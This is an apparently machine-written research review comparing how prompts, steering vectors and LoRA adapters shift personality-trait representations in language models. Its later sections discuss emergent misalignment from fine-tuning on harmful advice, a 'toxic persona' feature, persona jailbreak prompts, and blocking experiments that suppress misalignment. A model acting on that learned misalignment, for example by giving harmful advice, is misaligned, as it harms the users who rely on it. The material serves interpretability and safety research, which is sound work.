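A split-half cosine can itself be misleading, because a large shared part makes the halves agree. Suppose that 80% of a shift's squared length is shared, 16% is specific to the trait and 4% is noise that differs between the halves. The split-half cosine is then 0.80 + 0.16 = 0.96. Centring removes the shared part, which lowers the cosine to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.80. Researchers should therefore calculate the split-half cosine on centred shifts as well.

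### The arrangement of many traits

The project also compared how the traits relate to one another under prompting and under fine-tuning. For each pair of traits, the researchers calculated the cosine between the two centred prompt shifts and the cosine between the two adapters' weight changes. Across all 8,911 pairs of the 134 traits, the two sets of cosines had a correlation of 0.705. The researchers then shuffled the trait labels 2,000 times, and none of the shuffles gave a correlation as high.

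The following made-up cosines illustrate the method:

| Pair of traits | Between prompt shifts | Between weight changes |
|---|---|---|
| Kind and warm | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Kind and rude | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Warm and rude | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.99. Weights and activations share no coordinates, so we can't calculate a cosine between a prompt shift and a weight change. We can still check whether both place "kind" near "warm" and far from "rude".

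The correlation of 0.705 is between activations under the prompts and the adapters' weights. When the researchers used activations for both prompts and adapters, the correlation was 0.781. The adapters' activations matched their own weights more closely, at 0.865, so fine-tuning seems to have a distinct effect on how the traits are arranged. The match between prompts and weights also varied by layer, from 0.52 at the lowest level to a peak of 0.775 at layer 19.

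The draft post reports a similar match for broader groups of traits. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that account for the correlations among many measures. They found five factors in the weights and named them warmth, competence, fearful withdrawal, arousal and imagination. They then placed the 134 traits along each factor, once using the weights and once using the prompted activations. The two sets of positions correlated at 0.92 for warmth and between 0.81 and 0.83 for the other factors.

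### Text as a rival explanation

The shared descriptions could also explain why the arrangements match. A description of a kind character resembles a description of a warm one, so any process that depends on the text will tend to put the two traits close together. The persona-curvature wiki's *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B* reports that the geometry of an earlier set of adapters did no better than embeddings (vectors that represent what a text is about) of their training text.

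Two control sets, each with 100 adapters, help show where the arrangement comes from. In one, the researchers swapped the wanted and unwanted answers in half of each trait's training pairs, and the adapters' weights lost their factor structure. In the other, they gave each intact dataset the wrong trait name, and the structure followed the data rather than the names. The training procedure alone therefore doesn't create the arrangement, but the controls don't show whether it reflects the meaning of the training text or a trait variable inside the model.

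Similar activation shifts could also come from similar text. A prompted model and a fine-tuned model both write kind answers, and the activations over those answers partly reflect the kind words in them. The shifts could therefore be similar even if the two methods produce the answers through different internal processes.

To check this, the project also measured the shifts on the tokens of the user's question, before the model had written anything:

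| Measure at layer 16 | Answer tokens | Question tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter shift as a fraction of the prompt shift's length | 1.01 | 0.26 |
| Cosine between prompt and adapter, same trait | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Cosine between prompt and adapter, different traits | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Correlation of arrangements, prompt activations and adapter activations | 0.781 | 0.415 |
| Correlation of arrangements, prompt activations and adapter weights | 0.705 | 0.385 |

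The match is much weaker on the question tokens than on the answer tokens, so some of the agreement on the answers may come from their wording. But the weaker match doesn't prove that prompts and adapters work differently inside the model. A system prompt comes before the question, so it can affect the question tokens immediately. Training rewarded the adapters only for their answers, so it did little to favor changes in how the model represents a question.

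A better control would be to run identical answers through the prompted model, the fine-tuned model and the original, so that any remaining shift would come from the intervention and not from differences in wording. Heyman and Vandeputte did this for prompts by running the same answers through a model with and without the instruction.

The persona-curvature wiki lists other limits. The comparison covers one model, one training recipe and one random seed, and the 64 questions came from the 445 prompts used to train the adapters. No judge scored the answers, so shifts of equal length may not correspond to equal changes in the trait.

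### Vectors that differ but act alike

The 134-trait results suggest that two methods can have partly similar shifts. A July 2026 study of steering found vectors that were almost unrelated in direction but seemed to have similar effects. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. They wanted the models to mention the cue in their written reasoning, and built steering vectors for this in four ways:

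- **Contrastive:** a difference of means between the model's own reasoning that mentions the cue and reasoning that doesn't.
- **Synthetic:** the same subtraction, using reasoning written from a template.
- **Optimised for the cue:** a vector that gradient descent adjusts until the model is likely to write text that mentions the cue.
- **Optimised generically:** the same procedure, but with a target text in which the model resolves to consider any hints in the problem.

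The table gives the cosines between the vectors for the professor cue on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In these models, two random vectors typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

| Pair of vectors | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3.5 9B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive and synthetic | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| Contrastive and optimised for the cue | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
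| Contrastive and optimised generically | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Synthetic and optimised for the cue | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Synthetic and optimised generically | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The two optimised vectors | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

The optimised vectors were thus nearly at right angles to the other two in every model. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour doesn't imply a shared direction. This is possible in principle because vectors can differ in parts that don't affect the output, as explained in the null-space argument.

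These cosines are weaker evidence than they look, though, because the vectors had little effect in the setting where the researchers compared them. On GPQA with the professor cue, the contrastive vectors raised the rate of mentioning the cue by only 2 percentage points in Gemma-3 4B, 5 in Qwen and 6 in Gemma-3 12B. The large effects were on MMLU in Gemma-3 12B, where all four kinds of vector raised the rate by 24 to 28 points. Those were different vectors, built from MMLU questions and added at a different layer. They may well have been at right angles too, but the reported cosines don't include them.

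A more direct example in the same model is a contrastive vector built from BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Its cosine with the vector built from MMLU was only 0.04, yet it also made the model mention the cue more often on MMLU questions. Here the effect was substantial, but the two vectors came from layers 3 and 10, which makes their cosine hard to interpret.

A high cosine doesn't guarantee that steering will change behaviour either. When the researchers rebuilt the synthetic vectors for four different cues at one layer, the vectors' average cosine was 0.88 in Gemma-3 4B, but steering hardly changed that model's behaviour. The vectors may be similar because they all came from template sentences with much the same form.

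The size of an effect also depended more on the questions than on the vector. When Nguyen and colleagues applied a vector from one dataset to another, its effect correlated strongly with that of the second dataset's own vector (0.97) but only weakly with its effect on the dataset it came from (0.22). The first correlation is partly inflated because both measurements used the same questions. Even so, if answers to some sets of questions are easier to steer, several vectors can have equal effects without acting on the same internal state.

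### What a cosine assumes

Cosine similarity weights every coordinate of the residual stream equally, an assumption that needs justification for some comparisons. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the example of comparing a steering vector with a probe, a classifier that reads a property from the activations. The probe calculates a score w · h from its weights w and the activations h, while steering adds a vector v to h. Although w and v have the same number of entries, a change of units affects them differently.

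If a probe's weights w and a steering vector v are both (1, 1), their cosine is 1. Measuring the first coordinate of the residual stream in units one-tenth as large changes v to (10, 1), and w must become (0.1, 1) for the probe to give the same scores. The dot product, which is how much adding v changes the probe's score, is still 0.1 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 2. But the cosine falls to 2 / (√101 × √1.01) ≈ 0.20, even though the model's behaviour has not changed.

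One reply is that researchers study a particular trained model, whose coordinates are fixed. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry is a fact about that model, but argue that researchers who draw conclusions about other models should show that it is stable across random seeds and training runs.

Experiments also show the difference between reading and steering. *The Steerable Self* compares ways to change Big Five traits in small Llama models. Steering with difference-of-means vectors raised the judge's scores by about 25% at the best layer, but steering along a probe's weights did not reliably change behaviour.

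For two probes, a better measure takes account of how the activations vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores. Suppose that the activations have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation between them. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they seem almost opposed. The weighted cosine is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9) = 0.83, because the coordinate on which they disagree hardly varies.

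In the paper's experiments, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a truth probe worked in a new domain, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied mainly along fewer than 100. The ordinary cosine can miss a real similarity when the other dimensions add noise.

The covariance is a natural choice for probes because it describes how the activations they read vary. It isn't necessarily right for steering vectors, which can push the model along directions in which activations hardly vary in normal use. For small pushes, researchers could instead compare Jv₁ with Jv₂, the changes that the two vectors cause in the logits. This would show whether the vectors affect the output similarly, but not whether they act through the same variable.

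Researchers disagree about whether vectors from different layers can be compared directly. Nguyen and colleagues argue that they can, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Yao and colleagues object that having the same number of coordinates doesn't make two layers' directions equivalent, and that researchers need an explicit map from one layer to the other.

Such a map could change how similar two vectors appear. Suppose a researcher adds (1, 0) at layer 3, which causes the layers up to layer 10 to add (−1, 2). The total shift at layer 10 is then (0, 2). A second vector, (0, 1), added at layer 10 has a cosine of 0 with the original vector but a cosine of 1 with the shift it causes. The vectors from BBH and MMLU could be related in this way. Researchers could test this by adding the first vector at layer 3, recording the shift at layer 10 and comparing that shift with the second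 vector.

Braun notes that the average cosine between a steering vector and the individual activation differences depends on which texts the researcher pairs, even though the vector itself doesn't. Suppose the trait-showing activations are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the contrasting ones are (0, 1) and (0, −1). One pairing gives two differences of (3, 0), with an average cosine of 1. The other gives (3, 2) and (3, −2), with an average cosine of 0.83. The steering vector is (3, 0) in both cases.

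### Comparisons that count as evidence

The 134-trait comparison meets one of Campbell and Fiske's criteria but, on raw shifts, fails another. A prompt and an adapter produce more similar shifts when they target the same trait than when they target different traits, as the first criterion requires. The second requires those same-trait shifts to also be more similar than shifts for different traits under the same method, and they are not. The persona-curvature wiki's *Adapter x constitution, 16 x 16* gives a raw cosine of around 0.8 between any two of its persona vectors, so prompts for different traits look more alike than a prompt and an adapter for the same trait.

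Trait-centring can change a conclusion. When the project ran adapters together with contradictory prompts, the prompt appeared to win in 16 of 22 cases based on the raw vectors, but in only 8 after centring. Researchers should subtract the average prompt shift from the prompts and the average adapter shift from the adapters, because the shared parts may differ between methods.

A centred cosine should be compared with two reference values, the cosine with the most similar other trait and the split-half level. Suppose a sycophancy prompt and a sycophancy adapter have a centred cosine of 0.60. If the same prompt has a cosine of 0.55 with a warmth adapter, and the split-half level is 0.90, most of the agreement could come from warmth. If the cosine with the warmth adapter is 0.10 and the split-half level is 0.65, the match is specific to sycophancy and nearly as close as the noise allows.

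The other-trait baseline matters just as much when cosines are low. Adapters trained from different random seeds look almost unrelated even when they produce the same trait. *Weight-space geometry of the 134-adapter zoo* reports that their weight changes had a cosine of about 0.017 for the same trait, but only about 0.0013 for different traits. The project retrained 40 traits from a second seed, and each new adapter was closer to the original adapter for its trait than to any of the other 133.

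Researchers also need to know how much a trait's direction varies within one method. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracts vectors for the same traits while a model plays different characters, and finds that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness depends on the character. A prompt and an adapter that put the model in different characters could therefore produce different shifts for the same trait.

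Researchers can compare the arrangement of many traits even when the coordinates themselves don't match, as with adapters from different seeds. The comparison also tests Campbell and Fiske's last criterion, that the relations between traits should be the same whichever method researchers use. A match would count against the text explanation only if the prompts and training data came from independently written descriptions and the match was closer than embeddings of those descriptions predict.

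In activation addition, researchers add a vector v, scaled by α, at one layer, so the immediate shift there is αv. If they calculated v from the effect of a sycophancy prompt, its cosine similarity with that prompt's shift will be high at that layer regardless of how the model processes it afterward. They should therefore build v from other text and compare the shifts at later layers, after the model has processed the added vector.

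## What combining and blocking interventions shows

Testing a prompt, a vector and an adapter separately doesn't show whether they raise the same internal variable or produce the answer in different ways. Combining two of them can help distinguish these cases. For example, if a prompt and an adapter both push one variable towards its upper limit, adding the adapter to the prompt should change little. Blocking is a stronger test, in which researchers apply an intervention while holding a suspected variable fixed. If the intervention loses its effect, it works through that variable.

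### In-context examples and steering

The most precise account of how two methods combine comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat a model as if it were weighing two hypotheses: that it has a certain persona, and that it doesn't. In logarithms, Bayes' rule becomes a sum:

log odds of the persona = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

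Each in-context example is a question followed by the answer that the persona would give, so it counts as evidence for the persona. If all examples counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to their number, N. Earlier work had found that later examples add less, so Bigelow and colleagues let the evidence grow as a power of N. They treat steering as a change in the prior odds, because they expect an added vector to have the same effect whatever the examples are. The full formula is

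log odds = b + am + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength and b is the log odds with no steering and no examples. The constants a, γ and α set how strongly steering and examples count. The probability of the persona's answer is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

They tested the formula on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona's dataset has 1,000 statements, and the model answers yes or no to whether it would say each one. The persona would answer "no" to half of them, so a general tendency to agree wouldn't raise the score.

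Bigelow and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, using difference-of-means vectors and up to 128 examples, and also tested Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They fitted the four constants to the results at some steering strengths and predicted the results at the others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five datasets.

The following prediction uses made-up constants: b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5.

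| | No examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | log odds −6, probability 0.2% | log odds −2, probability 12% |
| Steering strength 1 | log odds −4, probability 1.8% | log odds 0, probability 50% |

Steering adds 2 to the log odds in both columns. But it raises the probability by less than 2 percentage points without examples and by 38 points with them. The formula also gives the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes more likely than not:

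N* = (−(am + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

With these constants, N* is 6² = 36 without steering and 4² = 16 with it. In the experiments, the predicted and observed values of this crossover point had a correlation of 0.97.

A large joint effect on probabilities is therefore not evidence that two interventions interact. Su and colleagues tried to get harmful answers from two versions of Llama-3.1-8B with prompts that invite an evil persona. The prompts succeeded 1% of the time on the original model and 76% of the time on the version fine-tuned on evil answers. Fine-tuning could have caused this difference by adding about 5.7 to the log odds of a harmful answer, regardless of the prompt.

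### Why additive effects are weak evidence

The close fit shows that a simple formula describes the model's answers, but not that examples and steering change the same internal variable. The log odds of "yes" over "no" are the difference between two logits, and many parts of the model contribute to each logit. The examples and the steering vector could act through different parts and their effects would still add up, as in the earlier toy model.

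Bigelow and colleagues also don't measure the model's belief in a persona separately. They assume that it equals the probability of the persona's answer, so "belief" could be just another name for the output. They report similar results for a task with no persona, in which the model had to learn permuted sentiment labels for financial news. The formula may therefore describe how examples and vectors combine in general, rather than anything specific to traits.

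The pattern breaks under very strong steering, and steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini. Cases where the effects of two interventions don't add together could be more informative, if researchers can find out why.

### An adapter under a matching prompt

The Personality in weight space project combined fine-tuning with prompting by running each of 16 trait adapters under each of 16 system prompts for the same traits (*Adapter x constitution, 16 x 16*, persona-curvature wiki). The researchers tested all 256 combinations on the same 64 questions and measured centred activation shifts at layer 16, averaged over the answer tokens.

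When the adapter and the prompt targeted the same trait, their effects fell well short of adding up. The numbers below give the shift along the trait's direction, with the prompt's own shift set to 1:

| Intervention | Shift along the trait |
|---|---|
| Adapter alone | 0.70 |
| Prompt alone | 1.00 |
| Both together | 1.18 |
| Both, if they had added | 1.70 |

One explanation is that both methods increase the same trait variable, which has a maximum. Another is a general limit on how far any combination of interventions can move the activations. If the first explanation is right, the effects of an adapter for one trait and a prompt for an unrelated trait should still add up, because they would act on different variables.

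The combined shifts for unrelated pairs also fell short of the full sum. The researchers fitted each combined shift as a weighted sum of the adapter's shift and the prompt's shift, where full addition would give two weights of 1. For traits from different Big Five factors, the weights were 0.68 for the adapter and 0.62 for the prompt. The matched pairs reached a similar fraction of the full sum, 1.18 / 1.70 = 0.69. Most of the shortfall therefore looks like a general limit on combined shifts rather than the limit of a shared trait variable.

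The ceiling may come from the text the model writes, since an answer that is already very organized has little room to become more so. On the tokens of the user's question, the weights for unrelated pairs were 0.96 and 0.92, close to full addition, and the shortfall appeared only once the model was writing. However, adapters hardly change the activations on question tokens, and small changes tend to combine additively whatever their cause. Running identical answers through every combination of interventions would show how much of the ceiling comes from the wording.

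Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to prompts, which would be another reason for the effects not to add. Costa and Vicente (2026) found in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that persona prompts produced a narrower range of activations in a harmfully fine-tuned Qwen3-235B than in the original model or a benign fine-tune.

The results were different when the adapter and the prompt targeted opposite ends of the same Big Five factor. Across 22 such combinations, about half of each trait's shift remained on average (0.50 for the prompt's trait and 0.52 for the adapter's), but the pairs varied widely. A prompt to be organized overrode the adapter for disorganization, whereas the adapter for anxiety mostly prevailed over a prompt to be relaxed.

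In the anxious–relaxed pair, the combined shift had a cosine of 0.83 with the adapter's shift and 0.35 with the prompt's. If the adapter and the prompt had pushed one variable in opposite directions, one of these cosines would have been negative. The cosines correspond to angles of 34 and 70 degrees, so the two individual shifts are at most 104 degrees apart, while exact opposites would be 180 degrees apart. Either anxious and relaxed aren't two ends of one variable in this model, or prompting and fine-tuning move that variable in different ways.

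These results cover one layer of one small model, and no judge scored the answers. Even without these limitations, combining the interventions would not show whether they change a single variable or affect the output through two separate routes. A single variable with a maximum of 1.2 would produce the same combined shift as two routes into an output with that maximum. Researchers need a blocking experiment to distinguish the two explanations.

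### Blocking and subtracting

Suppose researchers suspect that a direction u, scaled to length one, carries a variable for a trait. To block it, they replace the residual stream h with

h′ = h + (k − u · h)u

where k is the variable's value in the unmodified model. If u is (0, 1), k is 1 and an intervention has moved h to (3, 4), the blocked stream is (3, 1). Many studies set k to zero instead, which is simpler but can push the variable below its normal value.

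The share of an effect that the variable mediates is

share = 1 − (effect with the block) / (effect without it)

If a prompt raises sycophancy by 40 points normally and by 10 points with the trait direction blocked, blocking removes 1 − 10/40 = 0.75 of the prompt's effect. Researchers need to compare this with the share removed by blocking a control direction, since damaging a model can also lower its trait score.

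Subtracting a steering vector is a weaker test, because it can cancel an effect that arose in a different part of the model. In the earlier toy model, the preference for an agreeing reply was x + y + z. If an instruction raises x by 2, a vector that lowers y by 2 returns the preference to zero. But the instruction never changed y, so holding y at its normal value would leave the instruction's effect intact.

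*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's internal features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to identify 2.1 million features, took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and steered with each one. Adding the feature with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuned models may misbehave because this feature is more active, but subtracting it could also have offset a change that training made elsewhere.

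A vector for a different trait can have a similar effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial advice gave Llama-3.3-70B a misalignment rate of 40.7%. Steering it with an honesty vector from the original model lowered the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the steering method. We can't infer from this that the fine-tuning caused misalignment by making the model less honest.

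### A shared direction in emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment suits blocking experiments because different training sets produce it. If models trained on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice misbehave through the same variable, removing a direction found in one should also block the misbehavior in the other. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) recounts how Soligo and colleagues tried this in 2025, taking a direction from one fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B and removing it from that fine-tune and two others. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) reports that this suppressed misalignment across the models.

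All of those models were fine-tunes, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning and prompting share a variable. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, comes closer to showing this by finding a candidate variable with prompts and blocking it in a fine-tune. Nadaf ran the original Qwen2.5-14B on the same answers twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, their wording couldn't cause the difference in activations. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions, called a subspace, from these differences before using any misaligned model.

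Adding the subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while a random vector of the same length produced none. Nadaf then blocked the subspace in two ways:

- **After training:** removing it from a misaligned fine-tune while the model wrote its answers eliminated 36% of the misalignment, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 52%. Removing a random subspace had almost no effect.
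- **During training:** removing it at every training step lowered the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero. With a random subspace, the rate was 27.5%.

Removing the subspace after training tests mediation more directly, because it blocks the variable in a model that already has the trait. By this test, the subspace mediates about a third of the effect. The rest could come through other routes, or the block could have been incomplete.

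Removing a subspace during training changes what the model learns, which makes the result harder to interpret. The model also stopped giving the bad advice in its training data, and Nadaf's measure of how well it had learned that narrow task fell from 0.902 to zero. So the block may have removed the ability to play any reckless character, rather than a variable specific to broad misalignment. The random subspace had the same number of dimensions as the blocked one, but Nadaf didn't match how much of the residual stream each carried, so the two edits may have differed in size.

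Blocking a variable also differs from preventing the weights from writing to it. When Nadaf removed the subspace from weight updates instead of activations, the misalignment rate was 26.6%, versus 26.7% without the restriction. Training could apparently still change the variable in other ways.

Drake and Eberstadt got a less favourable result when they tried to block a fine-tune with a vector from prompts. They fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice and calculated a direction from the difference between its misaligned and aligned answers. Removing this direction lowered the misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left it at about 22%. A direction from a model fine-tuned on insecure code did not reduce the rate.

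Drake and Eberstadt also built a vector from opposed system prompts, using the *Persona Vectors* recipe. This vector could cause misalignment: adding it to the original model raised the misalignment rate to 11.5%. But removing it from the medical fine-tune left the rate at 27.3%, compared with 10.1% when they removed the fine-tune's own direction in the same run. The fine-tune didn't seem to depend on the direction from prompts, although they caution that this test was weak. Removing the vector worked best at the last layer, where it acts directly on the output, and removing it at every layer made the text incoherent.

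The two studies used different model sizes and training methods, and Nadaf removed several directions while Drake and Eberstadt removed one. A single direction could miss part of a variable that several directions capture. The disagreement therefore doesn't rule out a shared variable, but Nadaf's 36% may not hold for other models.

Drake and Eberstadt also show why subtracting isn't a substitute for blocking. When they subtracted the misalignment direction during training on medical advice, the misalignment rate rose from about 19% to 28%. One explanation, which Nadaf attributes to them, is that subtraction pushes the variable below its normal level and training then compensates.

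### Shared attention heads

Similar directions could still come from different computations. To look for shared components, Haseeb and Tahir studied attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention block. Their October 2026 study used three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B, trained on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. The procedure for each fine-tune was:

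1. Calculate a misalignment direction at layer 23 from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers.
2. Copy the output of one attention head from the fine-tune into the original model, and measure how far this moves the activations towards that direction.
3. Repeat for all 368 heads in the earlier layers and select the top five.
4. Let the fine-tune write answers while replacing the outputs of those five heads with the original model's outputs.

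Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tunes. If each top five were a random choice, the expected number of heads common to all three would be 368 × (5/368)³, or about 0.001. Replacing the selected heads also reduced misalignment:

| Training data | Full fine-tune | Selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
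| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The figures for random heads are averages over ten sets of heads from the same layers. The selected heads mattered more than the random ones in every case, and replacing the selected heads didn't make the answers less coherent. The selected heads account for roughly three quarters of the misalignment in the financial and sports models. In the medical model they account for 41%, compared with 14% for random heads.

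Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tune to another and measured how much each model preferred a prepared misaligned answer to an aligned one. On average, the transplanted outputs restored between 59% and 119% of what the model's own shared heads contributed to this preference. The heads therefore seem to function similarly in the three models.

Some of the overlap could come from the study's design. All three directions came from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written. The three adapters also had the same optimizer seed, which may have made them more alike. The final test used only nine prompts, though each had 16 answers per condition. Replacing a head's output also removes any changes that reached it from earlier layers, so the fine-tuning may have altered something in those layers. The study compares only fine-tunes,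 so it doesn't show whether a prompt would use the same heads.

### Misalignment from prompts and examples

Harmful in-context examples can also cause broad misalignment without changing the weights. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed eight harmful answers about finance or sports before unrelated questions. They presented the same answers either as examples of how an assistant had replied or as documents to consult. On a Gemini model, the examples caused 30 percentage points more misalignment than the documents for finance and 31.6 points more for sports. The documents caused less than 1% misalignment.

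The important difference between examples and documents seems to be whether the model treats the text as behaviour to continue. When Liu and colleagues told the model to continue the style of the financial documents, misalignment rose from zero to 68%. But the effect depends on the model, and several other models showed no gap between examples and documents.

The study measured only behaviour, but its paired prompts would be useful for testing whether a suspected direction inside the model causes the misalignment. If it does, it should be more active after the examples, and blocking it should remove the difference in behaviour between the two versions of each prompt. A direction that only detects harmful text should be about equally active in both versions.

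Measurements inside other models suggest some overlap between prompting and fine-tuning. The toxic persona feature that fine-tuning strengthens in GPT-4o also responds strongly to jailbreak prompts that ask the model to adopt a persona. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning strengthens features for role-play and jailbreak requests in four models.

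Su and colleagues found that persona prompts that elicited harmful answers activated an "evil" vector, while direct requests that failed to elicit them did not. But they measured the activations over the answers, so the difference in wording between harmful answers and refusals could explain the result. All of this evidence comes from measuring a variable, not blocking it.

### The three-by-three test

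A full test would use each method to find a candidate variable, then block that variable under all three methods. The table shows what evidence the emergent misalignment studies above provide for each cell.

| Method used to find the variable | Blocked under prompting | Blocked under activation addition | Blocked under fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No blocking result | No blocking result | 36% of misalignment removed (Nadaf), no reduction (Drake and Eberstadt) |
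| Activation addition | No blocking result, but the toxic persona feature responds to persona prompts | No blocking result | Subtraction suppresses misalignment (Wang and colleagues), no blocking result |
| Fine-tuning | No blocking result | No blocking result | 21.4% to 9.8% (Drake and Eberstadt), large reductions from replacing heads (Haseeb and Tahir) |

Only the last column has blocking results, and only the top-row entry tests whether blocking a variable found with one method changes the effect of another. The two studies in that entry disagree. The feature in the middle row doesn't come from activation addition alone, because Wang and colleagues chose their candidate features by comparing models before and after fine-tuning.

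Researchers could fill some of the empty cells by adapting experiments on refusal. Arditi and colleagues (2024), cited by Nadaf, found that removing a particular direction stopped a model from refusing, and adding it made the model refuse. To study a trait, researchers would first adjust a prompt, a vector and an adapter until all three produced equal trait scores, then apply the same block to each.

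If a single variable mediates the trait, blocking it should remove most of the effect in every column, whichever method was used to find it. If the methods take separate routes, each block should mainly reduce the effect of the method used to find it, so only the diagonal cells would show large reductions. The pattern could also be mixed. For example, prompting and fine-tuning might share a variable that an added vector bypasses.

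In the cells for activation addition, researchers should block the variable at a later layer, after the model has processed the added vector. If they remove the same direction straight after adding the vector, the effect disappears by arithmetic. They should also choose the layer in advance and compare the block with a matched null, as Eftekharizadeh recommends.

Each block should also be tested on unrelated traits. Suppose blocking a candidate variable for sycophancy reduces the effects of a sycophancy prompt, vector and adapter from 40 points to 5. If interventions for extraversion and pessimism keep their full effects, the variable is probably specific to sycophancy. If those effects also fall to 5 points, the block may have stopped the model from leaving its usual Assistant character, which would affect almost any trait.

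Existing studies offer only partial checks of this kind. Haseeb and Tahir found that replacing the heads changed each model's score on 30 maths questions by at most one, and hardly affected a benign medical fine-tune. Those results make it less likely that replacing the heads damages the models generally, but they don't show whether the heads also matter for other personas.

The empty cells under prompting may be the most useful to fill. If blocking a direction taken from a fine-tuned model also removed a prompt's effect on the original model, the fine-tuned model would be using something that the original already used.

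## Where the methods disagree

If a prompt, a vector and an adapter all raise the same internal variable, they should share any off-target effects of that variable, meaning changes in the model's behaviour other than the intended trait. Each method may also add off-target effects of its own, so some disagreement is possible even with a shared variable, but large disagreements need an explanation. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 found such disagreements.

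### The Big Five under three methods

In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) used three methods to raise each of the Big Five traits in Gemma-2-2B. They prompted the model with examples of all five traits and an instruction to adopt one. For activation addition, they added difference-of-means steering vectors at a single layer. For fine-tuning, they trained one LoRA adapter per trait. They tested only prompting and fine-tuning on Llama-3-8B.

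A classifier scored each trait from 0 to 1. The researchers also measured accuracy on 350 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and on 53 tasks from GAIA, a test for AI assistants. They measured bias with questions about social groups from BBQ, using only those whose correct answer is "unknown". A positive bias score means that the model's guesses follow stereotypes, and a negative score means that they go against them.

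The table shows changes in Gemma-2 relative to each method's own baseline. Each cell lists the changes from the prompt, the vector and the adapter, in that order.

| Trait raised | Trait score | MMLU accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | +0.91 / +0.64 / +0.78 | −0.06 / −0.14 / 0.00 | −2.7 / +5.1 / −9.4 |
| Agreeableness | +0.50 / +0.44 / +0.97 | −0.07 / −0.45 / −0.13 | −0.3 / −29.7 / −6.0 |
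| Neuroticism | +0.97 / +0.50 / +0.95 | −0.08 / −0.25 / −0.15 | +7.3 / −29.7 / −14.3 |
| Openness | +0.24 / +0.10 / +0.21 | −0.07 / −0.03 / −0.09 | +1.9 / −1.9 / +22.3 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.81 / +0.29 / +0.78 | −0.07 / −0.43 / +0.01 | −1.1 / +22.1 / −12.4 |

As in Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix, we can check whether different methods give the same pattern across traits. The methods agree on the target traits. All 15 trait scores rose, and the correlations between methods across the five traits range from 0.70 to 0.76. Their off-target effects don't match. The three methods changed the bias score in the same direction only for agreeableness, and the correlation between vectors and adapters is 0.01 for MMLU and 0.08 for bias.

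Correlations across only five traits are very uncertain, and the agreement between methods on trait scores depends heavily on openness. Openness rose least under every method, probably because the model was already high in openness. Excluding it lowers the correlation between prompts and adapters from 0.70 to −0.42. All the methods can raise the traits, but their results show little agreement on which of the other four rises most.

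The matrix is also incomplete, because Handa and colleagues report each intervention's effect on the trait it targets but not on the other four. If the agreeableness vector raised extraversion as much as agreeableness, these results wouldn't show it.

Some of the disagreement could come from the training data. The prompts and adapters used only answers that showed the trait. The vectors also used contrasting answers written by GPT-4.1 Mini, so the vectors may include differences in style between its answers and the originals. The classifier that scored the traits also guided the choice of steering strength, which may have favoured vectors that produce whatever cues the classifier responds to.

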